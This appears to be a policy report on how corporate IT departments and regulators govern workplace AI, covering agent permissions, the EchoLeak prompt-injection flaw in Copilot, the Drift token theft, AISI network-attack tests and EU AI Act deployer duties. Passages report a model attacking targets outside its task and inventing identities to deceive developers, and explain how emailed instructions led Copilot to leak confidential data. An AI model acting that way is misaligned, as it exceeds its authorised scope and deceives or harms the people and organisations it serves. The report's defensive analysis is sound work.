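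A pilot could easily miss the gap too. With 100 men and 100 women, the tool would recommend 20 of the men and 14 of the women, a difference of about 1.1 standard errors, which often arises by chance. With 500 of each, the same percentages would be about 2.5 standard errors apart, which is hard to attribute to chance. The gap wouldn't prove discrimination, because the two groups may differ in experience, but the company would have to detect it before it could investigate the cause.

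IT's ability to stop staff from misusing AI depends largely on who is misusing it. If a marketer asks the company chatbot to sort a stolen customer list, IT has good reason to act and a log to use as evidence. It is harder for IT to intervene when the head of sales tells the team to write letters that frighten elderly customers into buying more expensive policies. The prompts look like ordinary marketing, and IT would have to challenge a senior manager over something that earns the company money.

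IT departments can set an AI agent's permissions, but they have trouble judging how much to trust the model. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its permissions in a test where the older GPT-5.6 Sol often did. But the newer model did worse in fully simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which turned off the classifiers that normally block unauthorised activity. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did, and sometimes invented identities to deceive software developers.

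Both results can be right, because OpenAI used difficult or impossible tasks, while AISI used security exercises, in which attacking something is part of the task. The insurer's invoice agent does neither kind of work, so the IT department can't infer its likely behaviour from either result. It is safer to set the agent's permissions as if it might try to get around them.

Corporate IT departments can do little to prevent large-scale harm from AI. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, for example, it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. A criminal with such a model could attack a hospital that has never bought an AI product, and no company's process for approving AI tools would prevent it. The model's developer has far more control. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates as Critical, with tighter safeguards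 on cybersecurity help, and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

An IT department does guard against this kind of harm in one situation. If the insurer's security team gets the permissive version, a stolen login could give an attacker access to a model that refuses much less. The insurer's single sign-on then protects the public as well as the insurer.

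### Two approved tools that failed in 2025

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an employee an email with instructions written for Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could follow the instructions and pass confidential information to the attacker. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

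The EchoLeak flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, but Microsoft fixed it before the disclosure and had no evidence that anyone had exploited it, as Dissent (2025) noted in *Copilot AI Bug Could Leak Sensitive Data via Email Prompts*. The case therefore shows that an approved product had a serious weakness, not that the weakness caused harm.

A company with a good contract, single sign-on and well-trained staff could still have been vulnerable. A questionnaire or certificate was unlikely to reveal a flaw that Microsoft's own protections had missed. Customers could not repair the flaw either, because Copilot runs only on Microsoft's side. Microsoft's entry in the GCVE vulnerability database labels it an "exclusively hosted service". For the same reason, Microsoft's fix protected every customer, including small firms with no IT staff, without any of them having to install it. Beforehand,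 a customer's IT department could mainly reduce the risk by limiting what Copilot could open.

The other failure did cause harm. It involved Drift, an AI chat agent that Salesloft sold for sales and marketing. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep records of their own customers. These connections used tokens, which are digital keys that let one program into another without a password. Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to the client alert *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*.

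From August 8 to at least August 18, the thieves used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* by Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

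Several victims were security companies, including Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks and Tanium, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise*. These firms presumably have better security staff than most, but they still depended on a supplier that had lost control of its access keys. Cloudflare, another victim, found 104 of its tokens in the stolen data. It replaced them all, saw no sign that anyone had used them, and accepted responsibility for its choice of tools.

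IT's ability to switch off a tool was of little use here because the customers didn't know they needed to switch it off. Salesloft and Salesforce cut Drift's connections on August 20, 12 days after the thefts began. They told Cloudflare on August 23, and The Record reports that Salesloft cut the connections before notifying its customers.

Two ordinary controls, limited access and logging, did help. The thieves also got into a very small number of Google email accounts, but they could reach only those that a customer had connected to Drift. The thieves tried to hide some of their activity, but the logs survived, so companies could investigate what they had lost.

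The AI in Drift did not malfunction. Thieves with the credentials for an ordinary website plug-in could have taken the same records, so the case is more relevant to connected software than to AI models. It still matters for AI because assistants and agents become more useful with every system a company connects them to, and each connection adds a credential that could be stolen from a supplier. EchoLeak, by contrast, was a prompt injection, an attack that works only on AI. In both cases, approval meant only that reviewers had found no reason to refuse the product at the time.

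### When AI attacks a well-defended network

On December 1, 2026, AISI published the results of a test on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, which took five months to build. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The network follows many standard defensive practices. In earlier tests, AISI had planted a weak route for the models to find, but it planted none in this one.

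| Model | Completed runs in which it compromised the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Progress has been fast. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier AISI network in April, though that network did have a planted route and the model succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

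Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the results don't reflect what the public versions would do, because AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automatic security controls but no security team to monitor it and respond. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. Thesis9 compares this to an attacker who already has a foothold inside the company.

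Other conditions are harder to weigh. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. All 12 runs attacked the same network, so they show that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds reliably there but not how many other networks it could break into. The NCSC warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, it thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British companies' networks, especially those that fall short of its basic standards.

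Many companies still use controls designed for slower, more expensive attacks. A skilled human attacker might not spend weeks on a small insurer, but $10,000 would pay for about 60 AI attempts at $168 each. Criminals can't simply buy the version AISI tested. But the NCSC expects open models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, to reach a similar level during 2027.

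Companies also have to fix flaws faster. If a company installs security updates once a month, a newly discovered flaw stays open for about 15 days on average, more than 23 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. The comparison is rough, because a real attacker would also have to find the company and its flaw, but it helps explain why the NCSC wants companies to update internet-facing systems within hours. The agency also considers risk analyses from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. A vendor's year-old audit report and an approval that lasts until the contract is up for renewal have the same problem.

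Software that looks only for known attack programs is likely to miss more, because both Astra models built their own tools. The NCSC thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks, but someone has to respond in time. An attack that began at 6 p.m. on a Friday and took the median 15.4 hours would be over before 9:30 a.m. on Saturday. The test can't show whether a night security team would have stopped it.

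The accidental head start makes the result more relevant to agents that a company approves itself, because such an agent starts inside the network and usually has a login as well, which the tested models lacked. With ordinary software, a permission that is slightly too broad may do no harm for years, because an invoicing program uses its access only as it was written to, but a capable agent might find other uses for the same access. An IT department that copies an old program's permissions to a new agent therefore takes on more risk than it did with the program.

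Ordinary security measures, such as withdrawing old passwords and taking unneeded systems off the internet, still remove many of the easiest ways into a company's systems. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly through basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. In November, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September but said the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, according to Martin's (2026) *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

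### Do business buyers change how developers build models?

An IT department could protect people outside the company if its demands led developers to build safer models for everyone. Large customers bring in a lot of money, and improving one product is often cheaper than maintaining a special version for each customer.

Business buyers seem to influence the controls around models. Hardly anyone except an organisation needs features that block personal accounts, export employees' chats or check prompts on a company server. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer some of these features, presumably because businesses want them. But the features don't change the model itself, and people using the free version don't benefit from them.

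Evidence that buyers change a model's behaviour is weaker. Even the GovAI Coalition, with its hundreds of members, often can't get performance figures from vendors, so it will struggle to get them to change a model. Some of the Australian operators, which run essential services, couldn't even get proper notice of changes.

Hallucination rates are another reason to doubt that corporate IT control amounts to safety governance. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it hallucinated at a higher rate than its predecessor in Artificial Analysis's tests. This doesn't prove that buyers were powerless, because they may have cared more about the model's other abilities.

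All the operators refused one product, DeepSeek, but they were following government advice. A refusal by so many customers could put real pressure on a developer, but interviews with the operators can't show whether DeepSeek changed anything as a result.

Buyers may also push vendors toward weaker safeguards. A security team that tests its own defences has good reason to want a model that refuses fewer requests, and OpenAI's permissive version meets that demand. A manager whose refund agent keeps stopping to ask for approval may prefer one that asks less often. Even buyers who want safer products will mostly ask for protection from harms they would suffer themselves, so they are more likely to demand better protection for their confidential data than fairer treatment of job applicants.

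A buyers' group could test its influence by announcing that, in a year, its members will buy only models that score above a set level on a public reliability test. Researchers could then compare models from developers that sell heavily to the group with models from other developers, before and after the deadline. Most models improve over time anyway, so the researchers would need to measure how much more the heavy sellers' models improved. The researchers should also test the models on similar questions the developers have never seen, in case the developers trained for the test.

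## What does the law already require of organisations that use AI?

An organisation in the EU that uses AI must already avoid a short list of banned practices, help its staff understand the technology and follow data protection law. The detailed duties for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, don't apply until December 2027. American and Australian rules tend to cover specific kinds of organisation, such as federal agencies or power companies. To meet most of these duties, an organisation needs to know which AI systems it uses.

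### Duties that apply now

The EU AI Act has banned some uses of AI since February 2, 2025. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), this ban applies to the employer even if the vendor's terms exclude that use. If an approved meeting tool gains a feature that infers moods from faces, the company has to make sure nobody uses that feature on staff.

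Since August 2, 2026, the Act has also required some disclosure. A company that publishes a deepfake, for instance, generally has to disclose that it is artificial. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain these requirements.

Every deployer must promote AI literacy, including a company whose only AI tool is an approved chatbot. Companies originally had to take measures to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty when it amended the AI Act in July. Companies must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers were concerned about the burden on smaller firms.

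The training must still take into account what staff already know and whom the AI will affect, so recruiters may need a different course from programmers. General training also reaches employees who use tools IT doesn't know about, while few of the Act's other duties cover them.

### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an independent safety assessment under other EU laws, as many medical devices do. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring, or pricing life and health insurance for individuals.

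This list doesn't match companies' own risk tiers. The insurance company from earlier sections put a tool that decides refunds in its top tier, but refunds for complaints are not in Annex III, so the tool is probably not high-risk in law. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk, even if the personnel department considers it routine. Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool that materially influences employment decisions may be high-risk even if a person makes the final choice. The Act exempts some minor uses, such as narrow procedural tasks, but not if the system profiles people, which includes ranking applicants by how well they would do the job.

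The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, for Annex III uses and a year later for products. The July amendment took effect six days before the first deadline. It moved the dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Older systems may be exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully put one unit of a particular type and model on the EU market before the relevant date, companies can keep buying and using that type and model without the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could avoid duties that apply to an identical one launched in January 2028. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, in any case. The exemption may not last long for tools built on general-purpose models, because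 vendors often replace the underlying model, though not every replacement will count as a significant change. To rely on the exemption, IT would need to know when the tool was first sold and what the vendor has changed since.

### What a deployer must do

Suppose the insurer operates in the EU and buys a new tool that ranks job applicants for its claims department. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the legal text of the deployer's duties. The table's last column is a judgement about who would usually do the work, because the Act lets companies organise this themselves.

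| Duty | What the insurer has to do | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Use the tool as the provider's instructions specify | IT restricts the settings, and recruiters follow the instructions |
| Human oversight | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to oversee it | Personnel department |
| Input data | Make sure that any data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative | Personnel department, with IT |
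| Monitoring | Watch how the tool performs and inform the provider where relevant | Both |
| Logs | Keep automatic logs under its control for at least six months | IT |
| Notice to workers | Tell affected workers and their representatives before using the tool on them, for example to rank staff for promotion | Personnel department |
| Notice to applicants | Tell them that the tool helps to make decisions about them | Personnel department |
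| Suspension | Stop using the tool if it may present a risk even when used as instructed, and inform the provider or distributor and the authority | IT cuts off access after someone else notices the problem |
| Serious incidents | Immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Legal staff, using IT's records |

Standard settings may not meet the duty to keep logs for six months, which is at least 181 days. Microsoft keeps its Copilot audit records for 180 days by default, so a company that used Copilot for a high-risk task could fall just short. OpenAI's 30 days would be far too little. If a company can download logs from a vendor's servers, it has only a weak argument that they are not under its control.

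A financial company, such as an insurer, that follows EU financial rules on internal governance counts as meeting the monitoring duty, and it keeps the logs with the records those rules already require.

Incident reporting may be harder for IT, because a "serious incident" under the Act includes death, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A tool that unlawfully discriminates against women could cause a reportable incident without any leak, break-in or outage. The person overseeing the tool would have to recognise the problem, but Article 26 doesn't specify how often that person must check the rankings or compare results between groups.

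Public bodies also must not use a high-risk system that should be in the EU's public database but isn't. Purchasing staff can check this before they sign. Public bodies and some private deployers, including insurers that use AI to price individual life or health policies, must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they first use a system. Since July, they have been able to reuse parts of the assessment that data protection law requires. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a legal reference page, gives the maximum fine for breaking most duties under the Act as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

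### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer takes on the provider's duties in any of these cases:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

A provider's duties are much heavier and include technical documentation, a quality management system and a formal assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. An employee could accidentally subject the company to these duties without any purchasing review, perhaps by using the approved office chatbot to build an agent that scores CVs.

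Under the July amendment, the original provider must help the new provider by supplying documentation, explaining known failures and giving access for testing. It has no such obligation if it clearly specified that its product was not to be changed into a high-risk system. Chatbot vendors have good reason to specify this, and an employer whose vendor did so could have a provider's duties without the information needed to fulfil them.

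### A recruiter with a personal chatbot account

Suppose that in 2028 a recruiter at the insurer pastes 80 CVs into a personal chatbot account, asks for the ten best candidates and interviews only those. Nobody else at the company knows. Is the insurer the deployer of a high-risk system?

Whether a chatbot is high-risk depends partly on how its vendor presents it. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose system is high-risk if its vendor presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly if those uses are feasible and foreseeable. On this reading, a chatbot could be high-risk before a recruiter uses it. A ban on hiring decisions in the terms of service isn't enough if the vendor's advertising shows recruiters sorting CVs.

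If the vendor excludes hiring clearly and consistently, the chatbot isn't high-risk when sold. The recruiter has either misused it or changed its intended purpose, and changing the purpose would give the recruiter a provider's duties. A single request looks more like misuse, because the Act defines the intended purpose by the provider's materials, which the recruiter hasn't altered. But if misuse carried no duties under the Act, an employer would have fewer obligations when using a tool whose vendor had forbidden hiring than when using one designed for it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when a deployer becomes a provider.

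If the chatbot is high-risk, the next question is who counts as its deployer. The Act's exception for personal use doesn't apply, whoever owns the account, because the recruiter is using the chatbot for work.

There is a good case that the insurer is the deployer. The recruiter was filling the insurer's vacancies, and the insurer will hire one of the ten. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, employees who act within a company's procedures and under its control are not deployers. If ignorance were a defence, employers would have a reason not to look for unapproved tools, and rejected applicants would lose their protection.

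The argument that the insurer is not the deployer also draws on those guidelines, which describe authority over a system as "assuming responsibility over the decision to deploy the system" and over how it is used. The insurer made no such decision. A recruiter who breaks the usage policy is also acting outside the company's procedures, so the recruiter might personally be the deployer. That would be odd, because one employee would have to arrange human oversight, keep logs and notify applicants.

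An insurer is probably the deployer if it has no policy, or if its managers know about the practice and ignore it, because it has in effect left the decision to the recruiter. It has a much better argument that it is not the deployer if it has a clear rule, provides a suitable approved tool and blocks public chatbots, but it loses that argument if it discovers the practice and lets it continue. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

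### What data protection law adds

The GDPR already covers what this recruiter did. An organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the "controller" and is responsible for it. Who chose the tool matters less than why the recruiter used the CVs. The insurer collected them to fill its vacancies, and the recruiter used them for that purpose, so the insurer is very probably the controller. The answer might be different if the recruiter had copied the CVs to start a private agency.

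The insurer has no contract limiting what the chatbot's vendor does with the CVs, and it probably hasn't told applicants that the vendor would receive their CVs. Some CVs will mention a disability or trade union membership, which the GDPR protects more strictly. The Dutch data protection authority warned in August 2024 that entering personal data into a chatbot can be a data breach. It had received reports of such cases, including one where a medical practice employee entered patients' data.

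Under the GDPR, a controller must report a personal data breach to the supervisory authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. A company that never looks for unapproved AI tools may never become aware of a breach involving them. But the GDPR also requires appropriate security, so a deliberate decision not to look would be hard to defend.

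The ranking raises another problem, because the GDPR restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, if the recruiter never opens the other 70 CVs, the chatbot's ranking is arguably an automated decision to reject those applicants.

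Data protection law can also make it harder to check for discrimination. To find out whether an approved tool disadvantages disabled applicants or an ethnic minority, the insurer would need sensitive data that the GDPR generally forbids it to use. The European Union's July amendment lets deployers use such data for this check when strictly necessary. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The amendment doesn't require anyone to run the check, and the insurer couldn't run it on the recruiter's rankings because it doesn't have them.

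### Rules outside the EU

American federal agencies have had the most explicit duty to list their AI. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which required most agencies to inventory their AI uses at least once a year and publish the results. It set stricter rules for "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had to test these systems and assess their impact before use, monitor them afterwards, and stop using any that did not comply unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver. A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, required contracts to bar vendors from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent.

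California's rules on automated decisions in employment, which took effect in October 2025, cover software that ranks CVs. Employers must keep the data from such systems for four years. An employer whose recruiter ranks CVs with a personal AI account doesn't have that data, and might be unable to produce it if a rejected applicant complains of discrimination.

The New York State Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, comes closest to regulating shadow AI directly. Its October 2024 guidance explains how its existing cybersecurity regulation applies to AI, without adding new requirements. Under the guidance, companies should keep an inventory of systems that use or rely on AI. If they let staff use tools such as ChatGPT, they should consider blocking prompts that might expose non-public information. The regulation itself requires companies to report cybersecurity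 incidents within 72 hours.

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers 11 sectors and applies regardless of the technology an operator uses. As Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues describe it, operators must register their critical assets, report cyber incidents, and run a risk management programme that covers information security, suppliers, staff and physical hazards. They must report the most serious incidents to the government within 12 hours and others within 72. The register lists assets such as power stations, so an engineer's chatbot account would not appear on it.

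| Rules | AI inventory | Approval before use | Logs | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No general duty, but public bodies must register their use | No outside approval of each use | At least six months | Immediately, if serious |
| US federal memoranda of 2025 | At least once a year | Testing and an impact assessment for high-impact uses | Monitoring, with no set period for keeping logs | None specific to AI |
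| California employment rules | No | No | Four years for decision data | No |
| New York financial guidance and regulation | Systems that use or rely on AI | Checks on vendors, not on each use | Security records, generally for three years | Within 72 hours, for cyber incidents |
| Australian infrastructure law | Critical assets, not AI tools | No | No general period | Within 12 or 72 hours, for cyber incidents |

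The reporting duties in New York and Australia cover cyber incidents, so an unfair ranking of job applicants would not trigger them. The EU's rules for high-risk systems might require such a ranking to be reported.

### Complying without a complete list

Article 26 doesn't require a private company to keep an AI inventory, but the company can hardly comply without one. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written before the dates moved, argues that an organisation will need evidence of how it uses, monitors and logs each system. For an approved tool, IT can collect much of this evidence through the company login and the vendor's records. If a tool is missing from the inventory, IT can't save its logs or suspend it, and the personnel department can't tell applicants about it.

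Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues find the same weakness in rules for critical infrastructure, which assume that an operator can identify its systems, observe them and reconstruct an incident afterwards. With shadow AI, an operator may appear to comply but lack the records to prove it had any oversight.

However, a company can meet the high-risk duties without finding every chatbot. Annex III lists uses, so the insurer can start by asking who makes the decisions it covers, such as hiring, promoting or dismissing staff and pricing life and health policies. If 60 of its 5,000 staff make these decisions, IT and the personnel department can ask each of them how they work, give them a suitable approved tool and restrict who can export CVs. Some may still hide what they do, but questioning 60 people is feasible. The insurer can't narrow the search this way for data protection law, because any of the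 5,000 might paste a customer's details into a personal chatbot account.

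## How could regulators build on corporate IT controls?

Corporate IT departments are most useful to regulators for taking a named product out of use. Regulators could also get useful incident reports from companies, as long as looking for problems doesn't leave a company worse off than never looking. IT departments are poorly placed to control what employees use AI for, because a harmful request and a harmless one can go to the same product through the same account.

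### When does it make sense to penalise a gatekeeper?

Legal scholars have long asked when accountants and lawyers should be liable for their clients' frauds. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) used the term "gatekeeper liability" for penalties on private parties who could have disrupted misconduct by withholding their cooperation. An accountant who signs false accounts may gain little from the fraud, but it might have failed without the signature.

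An IT department is part of the company it is supposed to restrain and has no money of its own, so a regulator would have to penalise the company or one of its managers. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998), a survey of research on when companies should pay for their employees' wrongdoing, covers both options. Whether such penalties would work for AI depends on several conditions.

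The case for regulating through employers depends on penalties for the wrongdoer being too weak on their own. A marketer who leaks the details of 2,000 customers can't compensate them all, so the threat of a lawsuit may not make the marketer careful enough. The employer can pay, and it can also retrain staff or tighten permissions. The case is weaker when the vendor causes the harm, because a large vendor can pay for the damage and is the only party able to repair its product.

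Penalties are also useful only where the gatekeeper's own interests don't give it enough reason to prevent the harm. An extra penalty would probably do more to prevent wrongly refused refunds, which save the insurer money, than data leaks, which already lose it money and customers.

The gatekeeper must be able to stop the activity, and people must not be able to get around the gatekeeper easily. Kraakman considers this especially important for intentional misconduct. An employee can get around a chatbot block by using a personal phone, which is easier than finding another accountant when one refuses to sign. IT is much harder to avoid when an AI tool needs something only the company can provide. An agent can't pay the insurer's suppliers without access to the payment system, so a duty to limit agents' permissions suits IT better than a duty to stop employees from using chatbots.

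Few IT staff can judge whether a hiring tool is fair, so penalising them for failing to spot an unfair one would mostly encourage them to refuse every hiring tool.

Finally, a new penalty should prevent harm more cheaply than the alternatives. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says this is very hard to establish, particularly when a new penalty is added to existing ones. Companies that lose personal data can already face penalties under data protection law, so a separate AI penalty for the same leak may increase paperwork more than it improves protection.

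### Why a company may prefer not to look

A company that monitors its staff also collects evidence against itself. Kraakman describes this problem, which the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen analysed in 1994. If a company is liable for all its employees' misconduct, monitoring lowers its expected penalties by preventing some misconduct, but raises them by making the rest easier to prove.

Suppose the insurer's staff leak customer data through personal chatbots ten times a year, and outsiders discover one of those leaks. Monitoring would cut the leaks to six a year, but the logs would contain evidence proving three of them.

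| | Leaks a year | Share proved | Fine per proved leak | Expected fines a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 10 | 10% | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Monitoring, same fine | 6 | 50% | £100,000 | £300,000 |
| Monitoring, reduced fine | 6 | 50% | £20,000 | £60,000 |

With the same fine, the insurer would prevent four leaks but pay three times as much. The reduced fine means that monitoring saves the insurer £40,000 a year.

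*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) compares ways to design penalties for companies. As Kraakman later summarised them, the law can keep a company's internal investigations from counting against it, reduce the penalty to offset the extra risk of discovery, or penalise the company separately for failing to monitor. The last option can also leave the company partly liable for whatever goes wrong, so it still has a reason to prevent harm in other ways.

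A duty to monitor could easily lead to excessive surveillance, because a cautious company will watch more than the law requires. A regulator could limit this by defining how much monitoring is enough. For instance, it might ask companies to count connections from work devices to personal AI accounts and state that they need not read employees' chats.

### Rules that require a company to plan

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes rules by the stage at which the regulator intervenes. A technology-based rule prescribes equipment or procedures. A performance-based rule requires a result and leaves the method to the company. A management-based rule requires the company to study its own risks and plan how to control them.

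A technology-based rule might require the insurer's invoice agent to have a separate login. A performance-based rule might allow the agent no more than one wrong payment in 10,000. Under a management-based rule, the insurer would list what could go wrong, choose its own controls and check that they work.

Coglianese and Lazer find the case for management-based rules strongest where companies differ greatly and the regulator can't easily measure results. Much corporate AI use fits this description. A hospital and a water company may use the same chatbot for different work, and a leak through a personal phone may leave no trace an inspector could find.

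Some parts of the problem are simpler. Separate logins for agents make sense at almost any company, so a regulator could require them. Companies can measure the share of men and the share of women whom a hiring tool recommends, so requiring them to compare the two and explain large gaps would probably achieve more than requiring them to have a plan for fairness. Coglianese and Lazer note that regulators can combine different kinds of rules for different parts of a problem.

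The regulator must also decide whether a company has to carry out its plan. Massachusetts requires large users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but doesn't require them to follow the plans. This can still help, because a company may discover ways to save money. An insurer forced to list its AI tools might find that it pays for three that do the same job, and would cancel two without being told to. But if it found that its refund tool refused too many customers, fixing the tool would cost it money, so a duty to plan would not be enough.

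### What happened when food companies had to plan

American food regulation provides a precedent. In the 1990s, regulators began requiring companies that process fish, meat and poultry to identify where contamination could occur, set a limit for each critical step, monitor those steps, correct problems and keep records. Inspectors had relied on looking at and smelling the food, which doesn't reveal microbes.

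Three years after the Food and Drug Administration introduced the rules for fish, most processors' plans still did not comply, according to data that Coglianese and Lazer cite. Inspectors visited once a year and examined one product line. About half the time, that line wasn't running, so they could check only the paperwork.

Meat plants always had Department of Agriculture inspectors on site, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need five more years to review every plan. These results cover compliance in the first years, so they don't show whether the food became safer.

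An AI regulator would have the same shortage of experts and less time. If it had 50 reviewers who could each assess 100 company plans a year, it would need four years to review plans from 20,000 companies, and the models would have changed many times by then. Reviewing plans after an incident, or for a random sample of companies, would be more realistic than approving them all in advance.

Companies may also comply only for show. Coglianese and Lazer warn that companies can treat planning as a paper exercise and leave out any hazard an inspector is unlikely to notice. A company could do the same with an AI inventory, listing its chatbots and omitting the tool that ranks job applicants. Outside advisers are an unreliable remedy. *Compliance Gatekeepers* argues that these advisers rarely face lawsuits, even after enormous failures, and that the executives who hire them may not want anyone to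 get in the way of profits.

But internal reviewers can have real power, as they did at FinCo, the financial firm with the slow AI committees. Those reviewers were mainly protecting the firm, so a regulator should look for cases in which reviewers protected someone else. It could ask a company for the last three AI uses it refused or changed because of a risk to customers or job applicants, then trace one of them through emails, settings and logs. A convincing trail of dated decisions is much harder to fake than a policy is to write.

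In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash reach a similarly cautious conclusion about pollution. They think management-based strategies deserve more attention but are probably too unreliable to be the main form of environmental protection.

### Why DeepSeek was easy to block

The Australian government's direction against DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, is a rare practical test of using IT departments to carry out public policy. The direction covered DeepSeek's products, applications and web services. It is part of a security framework for federal agencies, so it was only advice for other organisations. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues nevertheless found that all 27 infrastructure operators in their study had blocked DeepSeek. Ten of them were private companies, and three had 100 employees or fewer.

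The operators agreed on no other product, which suggests that the government's advice made a difference, although some operators might have blocked DeepSeek anyway.

Blocking a named online service takes little work or judgement, because IT can add its known web addresses and apps to a blocklist. Employees had other chatbots, so they lost little, and a manager who follows government advice is unlikely to be blamed if someone complains.

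A notice telling companies to stop using AI to rank job applicants would be far harder to carry out. A recruiter who asks a chatbot to tidy up interview notes and one who asks it for the ten best candidates both connect to the same website. To tell them apart, IT would have to read their prompts, which would expose a lot of innocent work and still miss prompts sent from a phone. IT could disconnect AI tools from the applicant database, but the personnel department would have to make sure recruiters complied with the notice.

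Even the DeepSeek block was limited. The interviews showed that operators had blocked the service, but not whether every employee had stopped using it. DeepSeek publishes models that other companies can run, so a vendor could build one into a product with a different name. An operator would find out only if the vendor disclosed the underlying model.

Regulators could issue similar notices when they learn of a dangerous fault. A useful notice would name the product and version, list its web addresses, and explain the danger and what to do about data already in the product. In the Drift case, Cloudflare learned of the problem three days after Salesloft cut the product's connections. Regulators could have used an official notice on the first day to tell every customer to replace its access keys immediately, though too late to prevent the thefts.

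A mistaken notice telling companies to block their main AI assistant would interrupt work at thousands of them, and some disabled employees would lose a tool they depend on. Other employees would turn to personal accounts. The regulator should therefore target a single feature where possible, set an expiry date and give the vendor a quick way to appeal. It may also have to keep an unrepaired flaw secret for a while, because a public warning would help attackers as well as customers.

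### What else could regulators require?

The table compares eight options. The entries are judgements, because nobody has tested most of these measures on companies that use AI.

| Option | Failure it addresses | Cost to a small firm | Risk of surveillance or hidden use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI inventory | Nobody knows which decisions AI affects | A few hours a year if it covers only important uses | Staff may hide tools they expect to lose |
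| Log retention | Nobody can reconstruct a mistake | Low if the vendor stores the logs, otherwise high | High if the logs include employees' chats |
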